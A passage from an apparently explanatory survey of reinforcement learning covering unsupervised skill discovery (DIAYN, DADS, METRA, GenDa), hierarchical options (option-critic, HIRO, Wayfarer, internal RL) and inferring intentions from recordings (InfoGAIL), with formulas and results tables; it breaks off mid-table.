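The first term favours a wide variety of next states overall, and the second favours a predictable next state under each code. The reward for a step is

log q(s′|s,z) − log [(1/L) Σᵢ q(s′|s,zᵢ)],

where z₁ to z_L are other codes drawn at random. If the network considers the actual next state four times as likely under the current code as under an average one, the reward is log 4. Predictability also rules some behaviours out. The cheetah learned several gaits but no flips, because it is hard to predict how a flip will land.

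On the ant, DADS produced much less scattered paths than DIAYN. When DADS used a continuous code of two numbers, the ant's heading changed smoothly as either number changed, and the paths were more varied than with 20 discrete codes.

The prediction network also makes it possible to plan for a given destination without further training. A planner simulates several sequences of codes, runs the start of the best one and then plans again. Sharma and colleagues compared this with a goal-conditioned policy trained on goals up to 10 metres away in each direction. Beyond that range, the goal-conditioned policy got worse abruptly, while planning over skills got worse only gradually. When the reward came only on arrival, the goal-conditioned policy could not navigate at all, though it was trained without the help of hindsight relabelling. *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy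 Reinforcement Learning* (2020) modified DADS to need less data and tested it on D'Kitty, a small four-legged robot.

### Why tiny differences are enough

The maximum reward in all these methods is fixed by the number of codes. With four codes it is log 4, however different the behaviours are. A robot that stands in the middle of the room and leans a few degrees north, east, south or west can reach that maximum if the discriminator's input includes the robot's joint angles. Walking to the four doors would not give a higher reward, and would probably give a lower one at first because the discriminator has not yet learned to recognise the doorways.

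This happens because mutual information does not measure distance. Shrinking every movement to a hundredth of its size leaves mutual information unchanged, provided the discriminator can still detect the differences. The DIAYN paper notes that a slight difference in states is enough to tell two skills apart, and proposes random actions as the remedy. These help in a grid, where random steps move the agent around, but a robot with many joints can move them at random for a long time and stay in about the same place.

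Experiments show the same problem. Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation*, ran DIAYN and DADS in a maze for 250,000 steps. Both produced clearly distinct paths, but neither reached the right-hand side of the maze. *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2019) trained skills to reach the most distant states they could, and these skills travelled further than DIAYN's. The paper acknowledges that this comparison favours a method designed to maximise distance.

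A simple fix is to hide the posture from the discriminator. If it receives only the ant's x and y coordinates, the skills have to differ in where they take the ant. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, DIAYN needed this restriction to produce competitive navigation skills, and they also used it for DADS in their numerical comparisons. But someone has to know that position is what matters, which comes close to naming the goal. The restriction is also hard to apply to camera images, which have no separate entry for position.

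### Tying skills to distance in time

In *METRA*, Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) changed the objective to account for the distance between states, measured as the smallest number of steps the agent needs to get from one to the other. This measure doesn't depend on whether the agent observes coordinates or images.

METRA learns a function φ that places every state on a map with a few dimensions, and z is a direction on that map. The objective is to maximise

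E[Σₜ (φ(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ)) · z],

subject to the constraint

‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖ ≤ 1 for all states s and s′ that are one step apart.

The policy's reward for each step is (φ(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ)) · z, the distance it has moved on the map in the direction z. Summed over an episode, the intermediate positions cancel, which leaves (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)) · z. The constraint stops φ from inflating this total by stretching the map, because a state k steps away can be at most k units away on the map.

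Suppose z has length 1, the robot can reach a leaning posture in 2 steps, and the door is 15 steps away. Leaning can then earn a total reward of at most 2, and walking to the door at most 15. With a mutual-information objective, either could earn at most log 4.

The formula comes from replacing the KL divergence in the definition of mutual information with a *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how much probability one must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. Mutual information compares the actual pairs of states and codes, p(s,z), with pairs matched at random, p(s)p(z). The Wasserstein version is the largest value of

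E_{p(s,z)}[f(s,z)] − E_{p(s)p(z)}[f(s,z)]

over all scoring functions f that change by no more than the distance between their inputs. Park and colleagues set f(s,z) = φ(s)·z, considered only the final state and used codes that average to zero. The second term then vanishes, and the first can be split into a reward for each step.

Since the map has few dimensions, φ has to use them for the parts of the state that take longest to traverse. For the ant, that means its position rather than its leg angles. The effect resembles principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising data by its directions of greatest variation.

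Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods in five simulated environments, three of which gave the agent only camera images. METRA was the only method that learned to move a four-legged robot or a humanoid in different directions using images alone, although the floor was coloured so that the agent could tell where it was. Methods that simply seek new states did badly even on the ant, where the agent was given exact coordinates, because there is always another combination of joint angles to try.

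METRA's skills can also reach goals without further training. The direction from the current state to the goal,

z = (φ(g) − φ(s)) / ‖φ(g) − φ(s)‖,

is itself a code that the policy understands. METRA achieved the best results in all five goal-reaching tasks, ahead of a method that had trained a separate goal-conditioned policy.

Distance on the map is the same in both directions, but jumping off a ledge is much quicker than climbing back up. The shorter of the two times limits this distance, so φ may place the top and bottom of the ledge close together. Each skill also follows a straight line on the map, which could exclude some useful behaviour, such as going out and coming back.

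### Was mutual information really the problem?

In *Can a MISL Fly?*, Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) argue that METRA's success can be explained without Wasserstein distances. (MISL stands for "mutual information skill learning".) They begin by noting that METRA's program enforces its constraint with one penalty for all pairs of neighbouring states, so it controls only the average squared step length on the map, not the length of each step. After long training on the ant, that average was 0.988, but individual values varied widely.

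With this looser constraint, the objective for φ is approximately a *contrastive* lower bound on the mutual information between codes and transitions:

I(S,S′;Z) ≥ E[(φ(s′) − φ(s))·z] − E[log E_{z′}[exp((φ(s′) − φ(s))·z′)]].

The first term of the bound raises each step's score with the code that produced it. The second term lowers that step's score with randomly drawn codes z′, much as contrastive reinforcement learning does with negative examples. Replacing METRA's objective for φ with this bound did not change METRA's coverage on the ant.

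But METRA rewards its policy with only the first term. When Zheng and colleagues used both terms, the policy failed to discover skills. They call the second term an anti-exploration term. Suppose z is a direction in two dimensions and the agent moves exactly along it. Increasing the length of a step on the map from 1 to 10 raises the reward from 0.76 to 2.06 with both terms, and from 1 to 10 with only the first. The full mutual information reward therefore gives little extra for going further once the direction is clear.

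Zheng and colleagues used this analysis to build a simpler algorithm, *contrastive successor features* (CSF). It learns φ from the contrastive bound, then trains a network ψ(s,a,z) to predict the total discounted movement on the map that will follow an action. The value of the action is ψ(s,a,z)·z. CSF performed about as well as METRA across six environments, with each ahead on some tasks. It depended heavily on scoring steps by (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z, and performed very badly with the three other scoring functions they tried.

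Mutual information can explain how METRA learns its map, but maximising it alone doesn't produce skills that travel far. Zheng and colleagues interpret the policy's reward as a lower bound on a different quantity, the mutual information between codes and transitions minus the information the map retains about those transitions. On either account, skills travel far because the reward keeps growing with the distance covered on the map.

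### What such skills guarantee for later tasks

Even perfectly maximising mutual information would not produce every skill that a later task might require. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) shows this by representing each policy as a point whose coordinates are the shares of discounted time it spends in each state. The achievable points form a *polytope*, a solid with flat faces and corners. For any reward that depends only on the state, a policy's return is a weighted sum of its coordinates, so at least one corner is optimal. Each corner is also optimal for some such reward.

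In this picture, mutual information is the average KL divergence between the skills and their own average. Maximising it puts the skills at the corners furthest from that average, so each is the best policy for some reward. But it can leave other corners out. Suppose a robot's achievable behaviours are the following three and all mixtures of them:

| Behaviour | West room | East room | Corridor |
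|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| B | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| C | 40% | 40% | 20% |

The mutual information is greatest when half of the codes produce A and half produce B. The average of these two distributions is 45%, 45% and 10%. A and B each diverge from this average by 0.31 nats, but C diverges by only 0.04, so including C would lower the mutual information. Yet C is the best behaviour if the reward is in the corridor. Adding more codes would not help, because they would only duplicate A and B.

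What the skills do guarantee concerns their average. Let ρ be the distribution over states from which an agent starts adapting to a new task. An adversary then chooses the reward r, and the agent moves to a new distribution ρ*. Its total cost is its *regret*, which is how far its return falls short of the best possible, plus KL(ρ*‖ρ), a charge for moving away from the starting point. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that

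min_ρ max_r min_ρ* [max_ρ⁺ E_ρ⁺[r] − E_ρ*[r] + KL(ρ*‖ρ)] = max I(S;Z),

where ρ⁺ is the best distribution for r, and that the average state distribution of the skills is the best choice of ρ. An agent can start from this distribution simply by picking one of the skills at random.

The guarantee covers only the worst possible reward, and the tasks people set are rarely the worst possible. It also assumes that the agent can adapt in one exact step, without collecting data or training a network. Finally, it applies only to skills that truly maximise mutual information, which excludes METRA's skills.

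### Wider coverage and reusable skills

Recent methods try to make skills reach more states or work in more settings. SD3, an algorithm by Xiao and colleagues, keeps an objective close to mutual information but directly estimates how often each skill visits each state. It rewards a skill for visiting states that the other skills seldom visit, and a parameter λ controls how strongly this pushes the skills apart. At λ = 1 the objective equals the mutual information. A further reward encourages each skill to visit states that are new to it. The regions the skills visit therefore expand until they overlap, then separate and expand again.

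Chang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, use the fact that walking north and walking east on open ground are the same behaviour, rotated. They prove that if an environment has this kind of symmetry, so does some optimal solution to the Wasserstein objective. An algorithm can therefore consider only policies for which rotating the state and the code also rotates the action. With such a policy, a robot that can walk north can also walk east when given a rotated code. In simulated locomotion, they report that their method achieves broader coverage than a strong distance-based method. The proof requires both the physics and the starting positions to be symmetric, a condition that many furnished rooms would not meet.

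*Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) identifies two further problems with METRA. One is that its map φ changes during training, so an old trajectory stored under the code "north" may now point east on the map. The paper's algorithm, GenDa, replaces the stored code with the direction from the trajectory's first state to its last on the current map, a form of hindsight relabelling for skills. An extra term in the training objective keeps the new codes spread over all directions. Without it, φ could satisfy the objective by mapping everything to nearly the same place.

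The other problem is that METRA's policy takes the agent's absolute position as input. If a humanoid always starts at the same spot in training but starts elsewhere after training, the same code can produce a quite different path. GenDa gives the policy a compressed state that leaves out what φ already captures, mostly position, and keeps the rest, such as posture.

To measure coverage, Park and colleagues ran 48 episodes with random codes and counted the different squares of the floor, one unit wide, that the robot visited. GenDa's humanoid covered about 2,190 squares with exact state information and 124 with camera images. It had the best coverage in every environment they tried. They also trained a separate controller to choose codes so as to reach random goals, with these success rates in percent:

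| Robot and starting point | CSF | METRA | GenDa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, usual start | 35 | 52 | 83 |
| Humanoid, random start | 8 | 4 | 68 |
| Quadruped, usual start | 50 | 81 | 78 |
| Quadruped, random start | 1 | 4 | 35 |
| Dog, usual start | 1 | 1 | 55 |
| Dog, random start | 0 | 0 | 53 |

On the quadruped, METRA did slightly better than GenDa from the usual start but almost always failed from a random one. Good coverage in training is therefore weak evidence that the same skills will work from other starting points. With plain-coloured backgrounds it had not seen before, GenDa's image-based quadruped kept 81% of its coverage, compared with 41% for a version without the compressed state.

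These methods don't help much with delicate work. Park and colleagues note that an objective based on distance in time favours large movements, which makes it harder to learn the small, precise movements a robot needs to handle objects.

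## How do two-level policies choose an intention and keep to it?

To solve a task with a set of skills, an agent must run the right ones in the right order and for long enough. In a two-level policy, the upper level picks a code or a goal and the lower level turns it into actions. The lower level can come from skill discovery, or the two levels can learn together from the task's reward. Learning both together is difficult because reward alone does not encourage a policy to keep to an intention.

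### Fewer and longer decisions

Options are skills with a set of starting states and a rule for stopping. In general, the rule is a *termination function*, β_ω(s), which gives the probability that option ω stops when it reaches state s. For the option "go to the east door", β is 1 at the door and 0 elsewhere. In the usual *call-and-return* arrangement, the upper level picks an option, the option's policy picks every action until the option stops, and then the upper level picks again.

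Suppose a robot must pass through six doors to reach the far end of a building, with 20 steps between doors and four possible directions at each step. There are 4¹²⁰, or about 10⁷², sequences of single steps. If the robot has an option for each of the four doors in a room, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 sequences of options, few enough to try at random.

Learning from the reward also gets faster. If an option runs for k steps, its value is

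Q(s,ω) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(sₖ)],

where V(sₖ) is the value of the state in which it stops. Bootstrapping passes the value of a reward back by one decision at a time, so a reward at the far end of the building reaches the start after 6 updates instead of 120.

Each new option also gives the agent more to choose from at every decision. *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model* (Piriyakulkij, Lehrach and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the agent learn a model that predicts which goals will hold when an option ends. The agent practises in this model and rules out unpromising options before trying them in the real environment. In three Atari games and a block-stacking task, it mastered more goals than the comparison methods. But the researchers supplied the goals, in order of difficulty, and gave the agent a list of the objects on the screen.

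### Option-critic

In *The Option-Critic Architecture*, Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016) showed how to jointly learn the options' policies, their termination functions and the policy that chooses among them, using only the task's reward. The designer specifies only the number of options.

The rule for learning when to stop follows from the value of arriving in a state s′ while option ω is running:

U(s′,ω) = (1 − β_ω(s′)) Q(s′,ω) + β_ω(s′) V(s′).

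The option continues with probability 1 − β, which is worth Q(s′,ω). It stops with probability β and the upper level chooses again, which is worth V(s′). The slope of U with respect to β is therefore V(s′) − Q(s′,ω), or −A(s′,ω), where A is the *advantage* of the current option over a fresh choice. Training lowers the probability of stopping when the current option is better than a fresh choice and raises it when the option is worse.

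In a grid world with four rooms, Bacon and colleagues moved the goal after 1,000 episodes. The agent with options recovered faster than two agents that used only single actions. Its options were most likely to stop near the doorways, although nothing in the training marked doorways. In the Atari game Seaquest, an agent with two options used one to go up and the other to go down. With eight options, the method beat an early deep Q-learning agent in three of four Atari games.

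### Why options disappear

Bacon and colleagues also found that options tend to shrink during training. Single actions are enough to solve any Markov decision process, so longer options cannot raise the best possible return. If the upper level always picks the best option, V(s′) is the highest of the options' values, so no option can have a positive advantage. The termination rule can then raise the probability of stopping but never lower it. In the limit, every option lasts one step, so the policy no longer keeps to an intention.

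The opposite failure doesn't lower the return either. A single option could contain the whole optimal policy and run from start to finish while the others go unused. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, lists option-critic as having no objective specific to the options. Option-critic's training doesn't reward options for being long or for being different from one another.

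Bacon and colleagues countered the shortening of options by adding 0.01 to the advantage in the termination rule. If the current option is worth 4.995 and the best one is worth 5, this raises the advantage from −0.005 to +0.005, so training favours continuing the current option instead of ending it.

*When Waiting is not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2017) justifies this adjustment on the grounds that choosing an option takes time and computation. It therefore penalises the agent by η for each switch. If an option continues with probability κ at each step, the average penalty per step is (1 − γκ)η. With γ = 0.99, this is η for an option that always stops after one step, but about 0.11η for one that continues 90% of the time. The termination rule adds η to A, so another option must be better by more than η to justify switching.

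They tested this on Amidar, an Atari game in which the player travels along a grid of paths while avoiding enemies. Without a switching cost, the options soon ended at every step. With the cost, the agent kept the same option along a stretch of path and switched at certain intersections, where it had a decision to make.

The scores also improved, but they depended heavily on the size of the cost:

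| Game | No cost | η = 0.01 | η = 0.02 | η = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 512 | 535 | 880 | 854 |
| Asterix | 1,950 | 4,700 | 5,400 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 395 | 421 | 430 | 363 |
| Hero | 2,625 | 19,805 | 20,100 | 13,490 |

These agents counted only the immediate switching cost. When the agent also counted the cost of future switches, its score in Asterix ranged from 700 to 8,700 depending on η. The right η depends on the scale of a game's rewards, and a very high cost would cause the opposite failure, in which the agent never switches. An agent of the same family without options had higher published scores than the η = 0.02 agent in every game except Amidar, although its starting conditions were different.

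### Handing down a goal

The upper level can also give the lower level a goal to reach, as in the feudal scheme of the early 1990s. HIRO, the algorithm in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018), does this at fixed intervals. Every c steps, the upper level outputs a vector g, the change it wants in the agent's state. The lower level is a goal-conditioned policy whose reward, as *SHIRO* (2022) explains, is the negative distance from the requested state:

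r = −‖sₜ + gₜ − sₜ₊₁‖.

If the robot is at position 2 and g is +5, the target is 7. When the robot moves to 3, the algorithm changes g to +4 so the target stays at 7.

This arrangement avoids both ways in which options disappear. The interval is fixed, so training cannot shorten it, and the lower level has its own reward for following the goals it is given, so it learns to follow many different ones. It can learn even before the agent has found any task reward. But a fixed interval does not depend on where one part of a task ends and the next begins, and a distance over the whole state may give weight to irrelevant details.

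The two levels also make each other's data out of date. Suppose the upper level once set a goal of moving 5 metres and the untrained lower level managed only 1. After more training, the same goal produces the full 5 metres, so the old record is misleading. HIRO replaces the old goal with one that would make the current lower level act as the earlier one did, here a move of about 1 metre. Hindsight relabelling also replaces the goal, but it chooses the new one from the states the agent reached. Piriyakulkij and colleagues instead discard episodes that used an insufficiently trained option.

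*Feudal networks* (2017) are closely related to HIRO. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) identifies two main differences. The upper level of a feudal network communicates through an abstracted version of the state, whereas HIRO uses the state itself. Feudal networks also learn only from the current policy's experience, while HIRO can reuse old data.

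### Options from the shape of the environment

Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, point out that methods like option-critic and feudal networks learn their options from the task's reward, so they have nothing to learn them from when that reward is rare. Their agent, Wayfarer, bases its options on how the states connect.

A graph can represent an environment, with states as nodes and edges joining states that are one step apart. Let W be the matrix of edge weights and D the diagonal matrix of its row sums. The *graph Laplacian* is L = D − W. Each of its eigenvectors u, which satisfy Lu = λu, assigns a number to every state. The eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues λ change most gradually between neighbouring states. The first has the same value everywhere, so it does not distinguish between states.

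Take two rooms with three positions each. Every position is one step from the others in its room, and a door joins one position in the west room to one in the east. The second eigenvector is:

| | West, far corners | West, at the door | East, at the door | East, far corners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of u | −0.46 | −0.26 | 0.26 | 0.46 |

The values hardly change within a room and jump at the door, so an agent rewarded for increasing u will learn to leave the west room through the door, and one rewarded for decreasing u will learn to come back.

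An Atari game has far too many screens for such a table, so Wayfarer trains a network to approximate the first six of these functions, called *eigenfunctions* when they apply to a continuous or very large set of states. It discards the constant one. Each of the other five gives two options, with the rewards

r⁺ = uᵢ(xₜ₊ₙ) − uᵢ(xₜ) and r⁻ = −(uᵢ(xₜ₊ₙ) − uᵢ(xₜ)),

where xₜ is the screen at step t and n is 3. As in METRA, the rewards for successive steps add up to the total distance covered on a learned map.

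Some things change slowly whatever the agent does. In Freeway, a game about crossing a road, the smoothest function tracked the two slowest cars, so an option would earn reward for traffic it could not affect. Lintunen and Machado therefore also train the network to infer, from two screens a few steps apart, which action the agent took at the earlier one. This favours features that the agent controls. With this added training, the smoothest function tracked the player's position on the road.

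A second network learns the ten options, and a third learns the value of each option and each of the 18 joystick actions for the task itself. All three networks learn at the same time, from the same stream of play. Each option ends with probability 0.2 at every step, so it lasts five steps on average. Wayfarer has no learned termination rule like the one that shortens options in option-critic.

Lintunen and Machado tested Wayfarer on ten Atari games known for difficult exploration or long delays before a reward, with the same settings for every game. Two of the comparison agents, Rainbow and IQN, learn action values without options. DreamerV3 learns a model of the game, practises in it and gathers data from several copies of the game at once. These are median scores over several runs, after 200 million frames:

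| Game | Human | Rainbow | IQN | DreamerV3 | Wayfarer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 16,927 | 17,143 | 18,866 | 33,864 | 5,168 |
| Freeway | 29.6 | 34.0 | 33.6 | 33.5 | 33.7 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 0 | 0 | 2,524 | 5,108 |
| Pitfall! | 6,464 | 0 | −41 | −0.1 | −2.5 |
| Pong | 14.6 | 21.0 | 20.6 | 20.5 | 20.1 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 100 | 172 | 39,990 | 40,468 |
| Skiing | −4,337 | −14,734 | −16,085 | −29,924 | −29,730 |
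| Solaris | 12,327 | 2,111 | 1,867 | 5,859 | 1,870 |
| Surround | 6.5 | 9.1 | 5.3 | 9.5 | 7.1 |
| Venture | 1,188 | 0 | 692 | 0 | 1,625 |

Overall, Wayfarer did better than Rainbow and IQN and about as well as DreamerV3. Its gains came mainly in Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Venture. It was by far the weakest of the four in Beam Rider, and in Skiing it did worse than random play, which scores −17,098. Rainbow and IQN had somewhat easier settings, such as a smaller set of actions.

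To measure what the options contributed, Lintunen and Machado trained a version of Wayfarer without them for 100 million frames. On a scale where random play scores 0 and human play scores 1, full Wayfarer's median score was 2.51 times that version's, but its mean was only 1.21 times as high. Another version used options at random for exploration and never learned their values. It was competitive with full Wayfarer in the games that are hardest to explore but worse overall. The two agents also had different sources of random exploration, and when both were given the same source, learning the options' values helped only slightly. The evidence that options help exploration is therefore stronger than the evidence that they speed up learning from delayed rewards.

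In Private Eye, a single option learned to travel through streets, parks and secret passages for almost two minutes of play once the researchers stopped it from ending early. After 6% of the training, it could take the detective to a gun needed for the case. Reaching the gun by choosing one action at a time requires about 600 correct decisions. In Pitfall!, the options learned to cross a deadly puddle and climb out of holes, but Wayfarer never achieved a positive score.

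#### Unseen rooms

A skill may not work outside the place where the agent learned it. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, note that a policy for opening doors transfers only if it ignores details such as the door's colour.

Lintunen and Machado looked for such transfer in Montezuma's Revenge. They took a copy of Wayfarer from 0.4% of the way through training, when it had seen only the first room, and placed it in other rooms. One option moved right and climbed down ladders, as it had in the first room. Another moved left using ropes, and in a new room it also used a pole that looked like a rope. Both avoided the deadly skulls. These are two selected options from one copy of the agent, with no success rates, so they show that such transfer can happen but not how often. The rooms also share the same drawings of ladders,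 ropes and skulls.

#### From options to single actions

Wayfarer favours options more in newly discovered rooms than in familiar ones. For each room in Montezuma's Revenge, Lintunen and Machado counted how often an option had a higher estimated value than any single action. Random choice among the 10 options and 18 actions would give 36%. In the run they examined, the share was well above 36% soon after the agent discovered a room, then fell as the room became familiar.

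The way Wayfarer stores its experience helps to explain this. It records an option only at the step where the option starts, then records the individual actions for the steps that follow. The value network can therefore learn directly from those actions, and it gradually refines a rough route into a more precise one that no longer needs the option. Options also fall out of use in option-critic, but by the time Wayfarer's do, they have taken the agent to places it would rarely have reached by single actions.

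### Subgoals inside a network that predicts actions

Wayfarer finds its options by exploring. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) instead look for options in a network trained only to imitate. They first trained the network to predict the next action in recordings of expert agents that visited coloured cells in a set order. The recordings contained no rewards and no labels for the colour the expert was heading towards.

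They used two environments, both built so that every task is a sequence of subgoals:

| | Grid world | Simulated ant robot |
|---|---|---|
| Board | 7×7, 8 colours, 4 walls | 4×4, 4 colours, 1 wall |
| One subgoal | A fixed pair of colours, in order | One colour |
| Subgoals in each training sequence | 3 | 3 |
| Subgoals in the test sequence | 6 | 4 |

The test sequences are longer than the training sequences, and every pair of consecutive subgoals in them is new. For example, if a test sequence goes from red to blue, no training sequence had blue straight after red.

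#### Reading and steering the subgoal

To test whether the grid-world network represents subgoals, Kobayashi and colleagues trained *linear probes*, which are simple classifiers that predict the current subgoal from the network's activations (the numbers each layer passes to the next). With four possible subgoals, accuracy rose from about 30% in the early layers to about 50% from the middle onwards. It also rose over time within a sequence, as the expert's movements made its destination clearer. Accuracy could hardly be close to 100%, because the first steps towards two different colours are often the same.

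A probe can find information that the network never uses, so they also intervened. For each subgoal they trained a matrix U that changes the activations e in one layer:

e ← e + Ue.

Applying these matrices in the right order made the network complete the new, longer sequences with a high success rate. The matrices worked best in the middle layers. The network's own weights stayed fixed, so it must already have been able to pursue each subgoal separately.

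#### Learning when to switch

Those matrices required subgoal labels. To do without them, Kobayashi and colleagues added a second network, the *metacontroller*, which produces a code z at each step and turns it into a matrix U. The code follows the rule

zₜ = βₜ z̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ) zₜ₋₁,

where z̃ₜ is a newly proposed code and βₜ lies between 0 and 1. If β is near 0, the old code stays in place. If β is near 1, the new one replaces it. This β plays much the same role as the termination function of an option.

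During training, the part that proposes codes receives the whole recording, including what the expert does later, since the destination is often unclear at first. The part that computes β uses only the past, so it can also work when the agent is acting. The metacontroller minimises the sum over all steps of

−log p(aₜ | o₁,…,oₜ, z₁,…,zₜ) + α KL(N(μₜ,Σₜ) ‖ N(0,I)),

where o stands for the observations and N(μₜ,Σₜ) is the normal distribution from which it draws z̃ₜ. The first term rewards accurate predictions of the expert's actions. The second charges for information in the codes, at a price set by α.

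After training, β was close to 0 most of the time and close to 1 when the expert moved on to a new subgoal. No term in the objective penalised switching, whereas option-critic needed a margin or cost to keep its options from getting shorter.

The individual codes were less reliable than this timing suggests. Inserting a code for a particular colour partway through the ant's run raised the share of runs that reached that colour from 23% to 36%. When the ant had to go straight from one colour to another that never directly followed it in training, the success rate rose from 10% to 24%.

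#### Why training everything together fails

This result depended on keeping the original network frozen. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained it together with the metacontroller, most values of α led to a single switch at the start of the sequence, so one code covered the whole episode, much like one option that does everything.

With the frozen network, there was a point where slightly more information in the codes made the actions much easier to predict, and at that point the switches matched the subgoals. With joint training, there was no such point.

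A likely reason is that a frozen network can pursue only one subgoal at a time, so the metacontroller has to supply the next one when needed. A network that is still learning can adapt to a code that describes the entire route. The proposing part receives the whole recording, so it can send such a code at the first step and never switch again. In the ant environment, joint training failed even when it started from the fully pretrained network, so pretraining alone was not enough.

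#### Reinforcing the codes

*Internal RL* uses the codes as the actions of a new policy. This policy, π(zₜ | e₁,…,eₜ), receives only past activations and replaces the part that proposed codes, while everything else learned so far stays fixed. The new policy picks a new code only when β crosses a threshold. The agent receives a reward of 1 if it completes the whole test sequence and 0 otherwise.

Sampling one action at a time from the pretrained network has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of completing the sequence, so ordinary reinforcement learning almost never gets a reward to learn from. Choosing codes makes the search much smaller. If every code led reliably to one of the four subgoals in the grid world, six random choices would be right once in 4,096 attempts. The codes are less reliable than that, but internal RL still reached a high success rate in both environments. (For the ant,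 the published rates are relative to the expert, which itself completed only 70% of the test runs.)

Four other methods failed within a million episodes:

- ordinary reinforcement learning on the pretrained network's actions;
- CompILE, an earlier method that also divides recordings into segments with latent codes;
- internal RL with a metacontroller trained together with the original network;
- internal RL with a metacontroller that had to pick a new code at every step.

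The last of these is the most informative. Its success rate was also high at the start of training, so random codes helped it explore, but it could not learn a better policy from its early successes. Holding a code for many steps leaves far fewer choices to credit for a reward.

The tasks are small and combine a few separate subgoals that the training recordings had already shown. Each environment had only one test sequence, although the board layout varied. The metacontroller also worked better the closer its recordings were to optimal behaviour, which could be a problem for recordings of people. Kobayashi and colleagues urge caution about the size of the advantage and leave larger models, including language models, to future work.

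## Can intentions be recovered from recordings of behaviour?

Kobayashi and colleagues used recordings of agents that were all doing the same kind of task. Large datasets usually mix recordings of people with different aims, and a policy that copies their average behaviour may copy none of them. Suppose half the drivers in a dataset overtake a slow car on the left and half on the right. A network trained to predict the steering angle with the smallest squared error will output the angle in between and drive into the car. A network that outputs a probability for every angle avoids this, but if it draws a new angle at each step, it can start on the left and then swerve right. Giving the network a code for the driver's intention that stays fixed during the manoeuvre would prevent both errors. Recordings rarely include such codes, so the model has to infer them during training.

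### Adding a code to adversarial imitation

*Generative adversarial imitation learning*, or GAIL, trains a policy together with a discriminator, which learns to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the expert's. The discriminator scores one state-action pair at a time, and the policy earns more reward when its actions are scored as more like the expert's. The method treats all the recordings as coming from a single expert.

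*InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) gives the policy a random code c that stays fixed during each run. GAIL's objective does not reward the policy for using the code, so InfoGAIL adds the mutual-information bound from skill discovery, with a network Q that estimates the code from a state and an action. Skill discovery rewards any behaviour that reveals the code, whereas InfoGAIL also uses GAIL's discriminator to keep the behaviour close to the recordings.

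In the same year, Hausman, Chebotar and colleagues (2017) arrived at almost the same algorithm from a different starting point in *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets*. They wanted a policy that is unpredictable overall but predictable once the intention i is known, so they maximised H(A|S) − H(A|S,i). Zhou and colleagues measure the same quantity with goals in place of intentions.

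Both groups compared training with and without the extra term. The first row below comes from Li and colleagues and the others from Hausman and colleagues:

| Recordings | With the term | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Points moving in three kinds of circle | One kind per code | Circles, but the codes do not separate them |
| Arm reaching for two targets | One target per code | One target for every code |
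| Arm reaching for four targets | All four with discrete codes, two with a continuous code | Two |
| Two-legged walker running forwards, running backwards and jumping | All three, about as well as the experts | Jumping for every code |
| Humanoid running forwards, running backwards and balancing | Forwards and balancing almost as well as the experts, backwards less well | Balancing for every code |

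Li and colleagues also used 80 recordings of a person overtaking another car in a driving simulator. Their policy usually passed on the right under one code and on the left under the other. Ordinary GAIL passed on the right and then swung suddenly to the left once it was in front. Such a path can still score well because the discriminator scores individual steps rather than the whole manoeuvre.

The researchers knew the true side for each recording, so they could check the codes. From a single image and action, Q put 81.9% of the human data on the correct side. Chance is 50%, a standard clustering method reached 55.4%, and a convolutional network trained on labels reached 90.8%. The test was favourable, since the researchers had picked recordings with two clear manoeuvres and set the number of codes to two.

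### Recordings without actions

GAIL needs the expert's actions, and its policy has to practise in the environment. A video shows only a sequence of states. Ghosh, Bhateja and Levine (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Passive Data via Latent Intentions*, use such sequences to learn an *intention-conditioned value function*,

V(s,x,z) = E[Σₜ γᵗ 1(sₜ = x) | s₀ = s],

where 1(sₜ = x) is 1 if the agent is in state x at step t and 0 otherwise. The average assumes that the agent starts in s and acts in the best way for intention z. V is therefore an occupancy measure, apart from its scale, with an intention in place of an action.

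In practice each intention is the aim of reaching some state from the recordings. The method does not infer what the person in the video wanted. It takes each recorded step, from s to s′, and estimates which aims that step would have served. For an intention z with reward r_z, it computes the advantage

A = r_z(s) + γV(s′,z,z) − V(s,z,z),

where V(s,z,z) is the value of s for an agent that wants z. It then moves V(s,x,z) towards 1(s = x) + γV(s′,x,z), with weight α if A is positive and 1 − α if it is negative. With α = 0.9, a step to the east counts nine times as much for the intention "east door" as for "west door". This works best when the results of actions are predictable. Otherwise a lucky outcome looks like a skilful one, much as QRL overestimates the chance of a lucky exit from a teleporter.

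The network has the form V(s,x,z) = φ(s)ᵀT(z)ψ(x), and a later agent starts its own learning from φ(s). Ghosh and colleagues trained it on a million observations of a simulated ant in mazes, then gave an ordinary offline algorithm 250,000 steps with actions and rewards. These are the scores, out of 100, on two datasets for each maze:

| | Medium maze | Large maze |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier training | 45 and 45 | 18 and 26 |
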